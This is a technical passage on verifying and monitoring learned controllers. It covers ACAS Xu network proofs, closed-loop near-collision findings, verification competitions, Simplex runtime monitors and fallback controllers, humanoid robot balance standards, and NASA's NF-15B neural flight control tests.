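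For a more complicated plant, a suitable function is hard to find. Engineers can train a second network to serve as the certificate, and they do not have to trust its training, because a verification tool checks the conditions afterwards. One group of networks with certificates in the 2025 competition has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A separate Lyapunov problem, for a drone moving in two dimensions, has 275 parameters and six inputs. Both are very small by machine-learning standards.

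### ACAS Xu

The best-known case of a learned replacement in this field is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory for it. They therefore trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

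Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. A small error in a score can therefore change a left turn into a right turn, so a limit on the scoring error does not by itself limit the error in the aircraft's movement.

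Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily lets some ReLU units have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the repairs to a unit keep failing. The researchers checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks:

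| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | both proved for all 42 networks tested |
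| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties, one network each) | four proved, one false, one without an answer |

The 41 proofs in the first row together took about four and a half days of computing. The one false consistency property exposed a real difference between a network and the table. The developers had also seen this difference in simulation and planned to correct it by retraining.

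All these proofs cover only the networks. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids the intruder, a question Katz and colleagues left for future work. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that followed each piece of advice exactly and immediately.

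The analysis worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. It divided these states into about 1.27 million groups and calculated which earlier states could have led to each. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded the state before passing it to the network. If the rounded system could start at a safe distance and end in a near-collision, the analysis replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

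Bak and Tran usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause, and hand-written software also fails at this sort of boundary.

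Bak and Tran could prove safety only for part of the operating envelope, and only for the version with rounded inputs. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases in which the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they again found a near-collision with the original networks.

Simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. The developers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran repeated a test of that size 100 times under their own conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each test found an average of about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, all 150 million simulations found only about seven, so most tests found none. The simulations also missed the cases at the most extreme speeds.

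Bak and Tran's results show that the networks could have many proven properties and still steer an aircraft into danger. The results do not give a rate of near-collisions in service, because Bak and Tran sampled all speeds and angles equally rather than as often as they occur in real traffic. They also do not show that the compression caused the near-collisions, because Bak and Tran did not analyze the original table in the same way.

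### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Every year, researchers compare tools for proofs about the closed loop at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. The latest report, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, covers four tools and 12 problems. The results of one tool, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, show what is feasible on small systems:

| Problem | Variables in the plant | Hidden layers × units | Time covered | CORA's result |
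|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | proved in 33 s |
| Rotating body avoids a set of states | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | proved in 5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved in 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | proved in 2 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no answer after 95 s |

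Several of the 12 problems have variants, and CORA ran 23 cases in all. It proved 14, found violations in seven and gave no answer in two. In the docking problem, the simulated spacecraft seemed stable, but the calculated reachable set grew too large to be useful.

In the obstacle problem, CORA took about 180 times as long on the network with standard training as on the other network, which is the same size. The developers trained the other network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, which made its behaviour easier to enclose. Designers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

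The proofs also cover very few starting states. The quadrotor starts with all its angles and rotation rates at exactly zero. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its users had shrunk the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, leaving less than 3% of the original set. The problem closest to the unstable aircraft is an aeroplane with 12 variables. The model sets its mass, its moments of inertia and gravity to 1, and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the controller's command. Even with these simplifications, CORA found a violation within the two seconds of flight considered.

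Verification has become steadily faster. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over the previous year. But the 2026 benchmark problems are the same as those of 2025, and none comes close to covering the whole operating envelope of a real aircraft.

Tools for proofs about the network alone can handle larger networks. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while the ACAS Xu networks, which are still in the competition, have about 13,000 each. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that anyone has proved it safe. In many of the image problems, the tools only have to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture can change its classification.

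A tool may also report "verified" without having proved it. One of the seven ranked tools, SobolBox, samples many inputs and may then report that no violation exists, a result its author calls "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, which discourages guessing but cannot rule out errors.

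### What a proof leaves open

A proof about the closed loop holds for the real system only if its model of the plant is accurate enough. If the robot's lean grew by 50% per step instead of 20%, the permitted network error would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. If it grew by more than 90%, even the old controller could fail. A delay can be worse, because if each command took effect one step late, the rule u = −x would no longer damp the lean, and a series of small pushes could tip the robot over. The aerodynamics of the unstable aircraft change with speed, altitude and loading, so its designers would need a proof that covers a family of plants. In the competition's drone problem, the plant model is itself a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, and a proof for that model does not account for the approximation error.

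Engineers need evidence of how often the proof's assumptions fail in operation. If pushes stronger than 0.1 occur once in a million hours, the robot's proof does not support any claim below 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, because it does not cover those pushes, even though they may do no harm. For a target of 10⁻⁸, the aircraft's designers would have to show that gusts, sensor faults and all other violations together are rarer than that, or provide separate protection against them. However, measurements of the plant and its surroundings mostly remain valid when the network is retrained.

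Sensor errors reduce the margin. If the robot's sensor may be wrong by 0.1, the permitted network error falls to 0.6, and the engineers also have to check the network for readings slightly outside the safe set. A proof that assumed small sensor errors would not have covered Qantas flight 72, where the angle-of-attack reading was wrong by tens of degrees.

Controllers that use cameras are harder to prove safe because nobody can describe mathematically all the images that a runway or a street may produce. The controller in the taxiing problem takes camera images. To make a proof possible, researchers connected it to another network that generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image this generator can produce within the stated ranges, so it covers a wet runway or a dirty lens only if the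 generator reproduces them. *Science of Safe AI* notes more generally that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, because they usually have no mathematical definition.

The specification can be wrong even if the proof is right. When Reluplex showed that 35 ACAS Xu networks violated the second property in the table, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for this. A property that permits harmful behaviour is more dangerous, because a tool can prove it without revealing the mistake. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even a proven property of a network gives practical assurance only if engineers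 connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

Finally, the network on board may not calculate exactly what the tool analysed, because different hardware and software may round numbers differently. If engineers can put a limit on the difference between the analysed network and the one on board, they can add that limit to e. Reluplex itself also uses rounded arithmetic, for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Timing may differ too. One of the 2026 tools, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, whereas most of the problems specify a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals. No proof of this kind covers a bit flipped by radiation, the suspected problem on the JetBlue A320.

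### Guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The robot example includes small versions of all three.

The case for mathematical proof is strongest for systems with no independent safety function. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour in any reasonable time, and a proof covers rare situations as thoroughly as common ones. The proof's assumptions are written down, so other people can criticise and test them. A fairly simple program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system or the tool that found it. Engineers also don't have to understand what each weight in the network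 does. For example, CORA's users could prove that the quadrotor holds its height without explaining any of the network's units.

Bloomfield and Rushby know of these proposals but "consider them speculative". They see no feasible way at present to justify confidence that a learned system is free of faults, so they conclude that avoiding faults cannot be the main strategy for making such systems dependable.

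Their judgement is hard to dispute for an automated car, because the model of the world would have to include how cyclists and children behave and how they appear to a camera in any weather. The judgement seems too broad for a small network that reads a few sensors and controls a well-understood machine, because tools already produce safety proofs for such networks with simplified plants. It is not yet known whether the tools can cover a realistic plant and its whole operating envelope.

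The designers of the unstable aircraft could improve their chances of proving its controller safe by using a small network, giving it measured angles and speeds instead of images, and training it with the proof in mind. For systems that use very large models, Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the models from controlling the machine directly and concentrating proofs on components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. A simple fallback controller is an obvious candidate for such a proof, because the proof does not have to cover the learned controller's internal calculations.

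## Adding a monitor and a fallback controller

Designers who cannot prove a learned controller safe can try to build the missing independent safety function. They keep the learned controller for normal operation and add a runtime monitor that checks it and a simpler fallback controller that takes over when the check fails. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the fallback controller, so the size of the network no longer matters. This works well for a machine with a safe state, because the fallback controller only has to stop it. Without a safe state, the fallback controller has to keep the machine under control, often from a bad starting position and with very little time.

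### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the standard arrangement the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Zheng and colleagues use it as the last line of defence in their scheme for machines that contain very large models.

The monitor must trigger the switch while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. The recoverable set contains only states from which the fallback controller can do this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020)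 adds that the fallback controller must never take the system out of the set.

In each control cycle, a typical Simplex design goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the next state under that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the command goes to the actuators.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller's command goes to the actuators instead.

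A system that starts in the recoverable set stays there, because every accepted command and every command from the fallback controller leads to another state in the set. Some designs use a simpler switching rule that depends only on the current state. The designers shrink the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state can move in one cycle, and the fallback controller takes over when the state leaves the smaller set.

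The one-variable robot used earlier to explain proofs shows how little the monitor has to know about the network. The robot's next lean is 1.2x + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and it is safe while x is between −1 and 1. If the old rule u = −x is the fallback controller, the recoverable set is the whole safe set. The monitor accepts a command u if

|1.2x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 1

The faulty network in that example output +1 whenever x was between 0.100 and 0.102. At x = 0.1 the left side is 1.22, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback controller sends −0.1. The next lean is between −0.08 and 0.12. The monitor would work just as reliably if the faulty range were far narrower, because it checks every command as it arrives. The engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof.

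The recoverable set is difficult to calculate for a plant with many variables. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the usual methods may find only a small part of it, so the fallback controller would take over far too often. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller during operation. It accepts a command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest or an aeroplane flying in a circle. A longer path lets the learned controller use more of the operating envelope, but it also gives sensor and model errors more time to grow.

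With such a check, even the fallback controller can be a neural network. If its latest plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this arrangement is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, the arrangement prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

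### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system within a safe set. For the robot at x = 0.1, the learned controller proposes +1 and the closest acceptable command is 0.78, which gives a next lean between 0.80 and 1.00. The robot is still safe but close to the limit, whereas the fallback controller would have kept it nearly upright.

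A filter is therefore a good choice if the learned controller is mostly right but sometimes a little too aggressive. If the learned controller has failed completely, the filter may hold the system near the edge of the safe set for as long as the failure lasts, and a small error in the model or a sensor could then cause harm.

Researchers disagree about whether filters avoid chatter, meaning abrupt and repeated changes of command. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, and associate chatter with switching between controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as a drawback of filters. A filter with smooth equations may still chatter on a computer that updates the command at fixed intervals, so designers have to test the actual implementation.

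The usual remedy for repeated switching between controllers is to leave the fallback controller in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in charge permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) developed a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after its mistakes.

A filter needs an acceptable command in every state it permits, but it does not need a separate fallback controller. If the machine is unstable, the designers have to show that these commands can keep it balanced indefinitely, and a fallback controller would need the same proof.

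### How reliable the added parts have to be

Suppose the designers of the unstable aircraft add a monitor and a fallback controller, and divide the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour as the steam vessel's owners did, with 10⁻⁵ per hour for the learned controller and a pfd of 10⁻³ for the two added parts together. The vessel's trip only has to close a valve, but the aircraft's fallback controller might have to fly for another five hours and then land. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, its probability of failing in those five hours is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is half of the pfd allowed for both parts.

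A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour is ten thousand times higher than the target, so the second controller makes the designers' task much easier. But like the vessel's owners, they get this benefit only if they can justify the 10⁻⁵ figure. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that designers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor's rule may be simple enough for the argument about a possibly perfect channel to apply, but a controller that can fly an unstable aircraft through its whole operating envelope is probably too complex.

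### A balancing body

A balancing body shows how quickly a fallback controller may have to act. Engineers often model one as a linear inverted pendulum, which is a mass that moves sideways at a constant height on a weightless leg. Let the mass be 1 m above a foot that reaches 0.1 m forwards and backwards from its centre. The mass is at horizontal position x and moves at speed v. The controller chooses the point p under the foot where the load rests, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 m. Gravity then accelerates the mass away from that point:

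acceleration = 9.81 × (x − p)

The square root of 9.81 is 3.13, and the capture point is

c = x + v / 3.13

This is the point where the load would have to rest for the body to come to a stop above it. A body that is 2 cm forward of the centre and moving forwards at 9.4 cm per second has its capture point at 0.05 m. From the two formulas, the capture point moves at

rate of change of c = 3.13 × (c − p)

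If the capture point c is beyond the front edge of the foot, c − p is positive wherever the controller puts the load, so c keeps moving forwards and the body falls unless it takes a step. If c is over the foot, the controller can move it back by putting the load in front of it. Without a step, the recoverable set is therefore every combination of position and speed that puts the capture point over the foot.

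Now suppose the capture point is at 0.05 m when the learned controller fails and puts the full load on the back edge, at −0.1 m. The distance between the two points is 0.15 m, and it grows by a factor of e^(3.13t). The body is lost when the distance reaches 0.2 m:

t = ln(0.2 / 0.15) / 3.13 ≈ 0.09 s

In that time, the monitor has to detect the failure and the fallback controller has to move the load to the front of the foot. The filter on the Qantas A330 could hold an old value for 1.2 seconds, thirteen times as long.

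If detection and switching take longer, the monitor has to trigger earlier. The table shows the furthest capture point at which switching still succeeds after the worst possible command. The last column allows for an error of 5 cm per second in the measured speed, which shifts the calculated capture point by 1.6 cm.

| Time to detect and switch | Latest trigger point, exact sensors | Latest trigger point, speed error of 5 cm/s |
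|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.088 m | 0.072 m |
| 0.05 s | 0.071 m | 0.055 m |
| 0.10 s | 0.046 m | 0.030 m |
| 0.15 s | 0.025 m | 0.009 m |
| 0.22 s | 0 | none |

With a delay of 0.22 seconds, the monitor would have to take over even when the body is perfectly balanced. Shorter delays can still make the monitor trigger too early. If the learned controller normally lets the capture point move to 0.06 m when the robot reaches for something, a monitor that triggers at 0.055 m will interrupt every such reach.

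The fallback controller also needs its own margin. When the capture point is at 0.09 m, the controller can initially push it back at only 3 cm per second, and takes about half a second to return it to 0.05 m. Another push during that time could make the body fall.

The same equation limits the use of stored plans. Without correction during execution, any initial error grows about 23-fold in one second. A 5 mm error in the capture point would become 11 cm, which is more than the distance from the centre of the foot to its front edge. A plan for an unstable machine therefore has to include sensor feedback, so some controller still has to balance the machine while it carries out the plan.

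### Legged and humanoid robots

An industrial robot arm can be made safe simply by cutting its power and letting the brakes lock its joints. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for an IEEE study group, explains why this does not work for a humanoid. Its pose may be unstable even with every joint locked, and without power it may tumble or slump onto whatever is beneath it. Current models average 163 cm tall and 66 kg. For a robot of that weight with the dimensions of the balancing example, a 100-newton push lasting a tenth of a second is roughly enough to move the capture point from 0.05 m to the edge of the foot.

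A real robot can also take a step, swing its arms or bend. Stepping enlarges the recoverable set, but it makes the monitor and fallback controller much more complicated. In fast walking, the capture point regularly moves outside the supporting foot, so a monitor that used the standing rule would interrupt almost every step. The monitor has to check instead whether the robot can put its next foot down in time and in the right place. The fallback controller then needs data on where the floor is and whether a person or a box is on it.

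According to Prather and Keller, many advanced humanoids balance using methods such as model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with an explicit model of the robot. Other developers train walking by reinforcement learning. All About Industries' *Hybrid AI teaches robots to walk* describes a project at the German research centre DFKI that addresses the problem that nobody can prove such learned decisions correct. The researchers built simplified models of the robot's movement that they can verify, used them to define the rewards in training, and let the robot check its decisions against them. This check is a form of runtime monitoring, and its reliability is limited by the accuracy of the simplified models.

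Prather and Keller conclude that balancing is part of the safety system, and they doubt that SILs suit it. Failure rates per hour describe worn or broken parts well, but a robot can fall with every part working, because whether it recovers from a stumble depends on its posture, the floor and the push. This is a good objection to using component failure rates alone, but a buyer still needs to know how often the robot falls. Makers could estimate that from how often it stumbles or is pushed and the share of those events that end in a fall. Prather and Keller add that no standard test for balance functions exists yet.

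The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting the first safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out household robots. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses. In its project proposal, ISO explained that its standards for driverless trucks, industrial arms and personal care robots did not cover these machines, although factories were already using them.

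The draft is still at an early stage. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025. By June 2026 the draft had reached consultation within the committee, and it still has to go to a wider vote. Carole Franklin of the US automation association A3 expects publication around May 2028. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), she names falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the draft has to address. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

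Manufacturers are already building humanoid robots in large numbers, before the standard is in place. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). A fleet of that size could soon provide a useful record of falls per operating hour, but only if owners report harmless falls as well as those that cause injuries.

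### Needless switching

A monitor that triggers early enough to be safe will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS studied this trade-off for Hitachi, using a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from a list of what can go wrong with the learned part and adds a protective measure for each risk.

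The researchers ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many completed the task. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports that every measure made the arm safer and that combining them all worked better than using any one alone. In some scenarios, however, the protection intervened when the learned controller would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable and such caution generally desirable.

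That judgement is reasonable for an arm, which can simply stop. The published summary gives no percentages, so the result shows only the direction of the trade-off. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, they would support a claim no stronger than about 3 × 10⁻⁴ harmful outcomes per scenario, and only for the simulated mix of human movements.

If the system has no safe state, a needless switch is itself a danger. Even a handover between two approved computers can go wrong, as it may have done on the JetBlue A320. The total rate of dangerous events is roughly

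learned controller's failures × chance that the monitor or fallback fails + needless switches × chance that the handover goes wrong

Suppose the unstable aircraft's monitor switches needlessly once in 100 hours, and one handover in 100,000 goes wrong. With the earlier figures, the total is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ per hour

The needless switches would cause ten times as many dangerous events as the failures they were meant to protect against, so a more sensitive monitor would probably make this aircraft less safe.

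The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how much effort it takes to avoid needless switching. It monitors a human pilot, and it rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

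To decide when an intervention counts as needless, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. From these flights they concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough to make most pilots switch the system off. The designers also gave pilots a second mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Staff who run a factory robot would have similar reasons to ask for smaller margins if the monitor kept interrupting production.

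Most research on monitored learned controllers reports whether the system stayed safe, which is easier to show than a low rate of needless switching. Jäger and colleagues addressed both. They gave a mobile robot several fallback controllers and calculated during operation which of them could recover from the current situation, so that the learned controller could use more of the operating envelope. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller was in control. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. These results show the method works with real neural networks, but the tests ran for far fewer hours than are needed to support a rate such as 10⁻⁸.

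### Causes that disable both controllers

The monitor, the fallback controller and the learned controller often read the same sensors. If the balancing robot's speed sensor reads 10 cm per second too low, all three calculate a capture point that is 3 cm too far back. The monitor may then accept a command that makes the robot fall, and the fallback controller would base its recovery on the same wrong speed.

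A false reading can also make a healthy fallback controller cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a navigation failure might lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the incoming data and blocked the automatic recovery whenever a supporting system had failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre, but it also removes the protection while the recovery is blocked. The designers of an unstable aircraft could not simply block its fallback controller, because something has to keep flying the aircraft.

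Separate sensors help, but engineers can still build the same mistake into both the network and the monitor. If they train the network in a simulator that underestimates gusts and use the same simulator to calculate the recoverable set, the network will handle strong gusts poorly and the monitor will switch to the fallback too late. To avoid this, they could base the monitor on measurements from the real machine and have a different team check its assumptions.

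### When the result is an independent safety function

A wheeled delivery robot that stays upright when it stops can have an independent safety function against driving into people. A separate obstacle sensor and a simple circuit apply the brakes, however badly the learned controller behaves. The designers need evidence that the sensor, circuit and brakes work, and can then relax the safety target for the learned controller.

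A humanoid in a fenced area can have an independent safety function. If opening the gate cuts the power, and the gate is far enough away that the robot finishes falling before anyone can reach it, the fall harms nobody. This doesn't work without the fence. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, that a robot could stand still with both feet on the ground when someone comes closer than about the robot's own height. That lowers the risk, but standing still requires balance control, so the protection still depends on a working controller.

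The unstable aircraft is a borderline case. A second flight control system with its own sensors, computers and power supply can protect against errors in the learned controller, but it has to use the same elevators. This is a limited problem, because most of the evidence that the elevators are reliable still applies when the control logic changes. The designers would have to check that the learned controller does not wear out or damage the actuators, and that the second system can always override its commands. They could then claim an independent safety function against faults in the learned controller, though not against a jammed elevator.

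If the monitor and the fallback controller run on the learned controller's processor and read its only motion sensor, they are more like a limit inside the software than an independent safety function. They can still catch many of the network's errors, and designers should probably include them, but the assurance case cannot treat their failures as independent of the network's.

Designers can also give the learned controller a different task. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with separate layers for stability, guidance, route and mission, each with its own monitor and fallback controller. If a conventional controller keeps a robot balanced and a network only chooses where it should walk, the network's mistakes are bad destinations, which the conventional controller can reject while keeping the robot upright.

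## Trials of learned controllers in aircraft and insulin pumps

Learned controllers have flown fighter aircraft and dosed people with insulin. These trials involved real aircraft and people, which no simulator fully reproduces. But in nearly all of them, a backup could take over if the network failed, such as a conventional control law, a pilot who could switch it off, or medical staff monitoring glucose. The results therefore reflect how the network and its backups performed together, and ordinary users would not have some of those backups.

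### NASA's NF-15B

In 2006, NASA used the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, to test whether a neural network could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who had landed severely damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky, and that NASA hoped to make such landings depend less on skill and luck. The NF-15B had extra movable surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. It was unstable when the canards were fixed, and no mechanical linkage connected the pilot's stick to the control surfaces.

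The network did not replace the conventional control law. It added a correction to the law's commands, in four steps:

1. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would give.
2. The control law used simplified equations of motion to calculate which surface positions would produce that response.
3. Conventional feedback corrected the remaining error.
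4. If the error was still larger than a threshold, the network added its own correction.

There were three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes them as deep-learning networks, but each one only multiplied between six and ten inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which their developers trained on the ground and then fixed, these learned during the flight. Eighty times a second, each weight changed by

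−G × (error × input + damping term) × 0.0125 s

where G sets the speed of learning. As long as the error stayed above the threshold, the weights kept changing. The engineers did not want the networks to react to every small error, so they simulated moderately aggressive manoeuvres and set the thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw.

NASA simulated two kinds of damage in flight. In one, the software froze the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail that provides most of the pitch and roll control. In the other, it weakened or reversed the canards' response to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable.

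### Limits and reversion on the NF-15B

The flight control system had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single research computer. A fault in that computer could have sent a large wrong command at high speed. The engineers therefore built a "floating limiter", which allowed large corrections only if they developed slowly. They did not use a low fixed cap because a badly damaged aircraft may need a large correction.

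As an illustration, suppose the limiter passes any command within 2 units of a central value, which can move by 1 unit per second to follow the network. A correction that grows to 6 units over ten seconds passes unchanged. If the network's command jumps to 6 units, the limiter passes 2 at once and the rest at 1 unit per second. The research system switched off if a command stayed at the edge of the permitted range for too long, or immediately if it crossed a fixed outer limit. The limiter would have passed a slow drift towards a wrong value until it reached the outer limit, so the pilots still had to watch for such drifts.

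The pilots had three ways to switch off the research system. Engaging it with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room approved each selection and then checked it. The flights stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below 95% of the speed of sound.

The structure needed protection too, because the failures and the recovery from them put the control surfaces in unusual combinations of positions. In one test, the software froze the left stabilator 4 degrees from its normal position. The right stabilator moved by 3 degrees to compensate, and each aileron moved by more than 5. The engineers wanted the flight computer to calculate and monitor the resulting loads, but the load model did not fit in its memory. So they restricted the flights to manoeuvres in which the predicted load was at most 70% of the design limit, and the control room watched the loads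 in real time. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough for an onboard monitor.

NASA had introduced networks gradually. Tech Briefs describes an earlier stage on an F-15 in which the network received live flight data but its outputs went only to recording instruments. This kind of test, often called shadow mode, is safe and can expose absurd outputs, but it cannot show how the aircraft would respond to the network's commands over time, because another controller is flying the aircraft and determines the network's next inputs.

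In a later stage, a network trained in advance gave the control law estimates of the aircraft's stability and response to its controls. The pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional mode. NASA told FlightGlobal that this network worked extremely well over 15 flights, although it overshot slightly in pitch and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

### Handling results

Two test pilots flew the NF-15B in formation with another aircraft and rated its handling in three conditions: undamaged, with the frozen stabilator, and with the frozen stabilator and the networks switched on. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the frozen stabilator halved the expected turning force in pitch. It also made the aircraft roll more than it pitched when the pilot pulled the stick.

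The networks generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft now tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's movement and make the swings larger. This is a serious fault close to another aircraft. The error a network is trained to reduce can be a poor measure of safety. Here, that error was the difference between the aircraft and a reference model, and it did not account for the pilot's reactions.

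NASA froze the stabilator at three different positions, but once the aircraft had retrimmed itself, it responded to small stick movements in almost the same way in all three tests. The positions differed mainly in how soon a large manoeuvre would drive the remaining surfaces to their limits.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers the other kind of damage, a sudden loss of stability. In this case, the networks improved the aircraft's stability margins, which measure how much further its behaviour could change before it became unstable.

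The conventional control law was partly responsible for the result, and the engineers had to redesign it. The first version used simplified equations of motion in roll, pitch and yaw. With one side of the tail frozen, a command in one direction caused strong movement in another, and the networks did not reduce this unwanted movement. The engineers replaced the yaw part with a classical design, and the networks then worked better.

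These flights are therefore evidence about adding a small network to a conventional control law, but only weak evidence about replacing that law. The damage was also simulated in software, so switching off the research system would presumably have given the pilot back a working stabilator, an option pilots don't have when the damage is real.

The tests also took place over a thinly populated part of the Mojave Desert. Ladkin points out that this protects people less than it seems, because an aircraft in trouble may come down tens of kilometres away. He quotes two researchers as saying that engineers verify such networks by random simulation over "an exhaustive state space". Random simulation cannot exhaust a continuous range of states, and in the ACAS Xu study it missed most of the collisions that a systematic search found.

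### Learned tactics and learned stability

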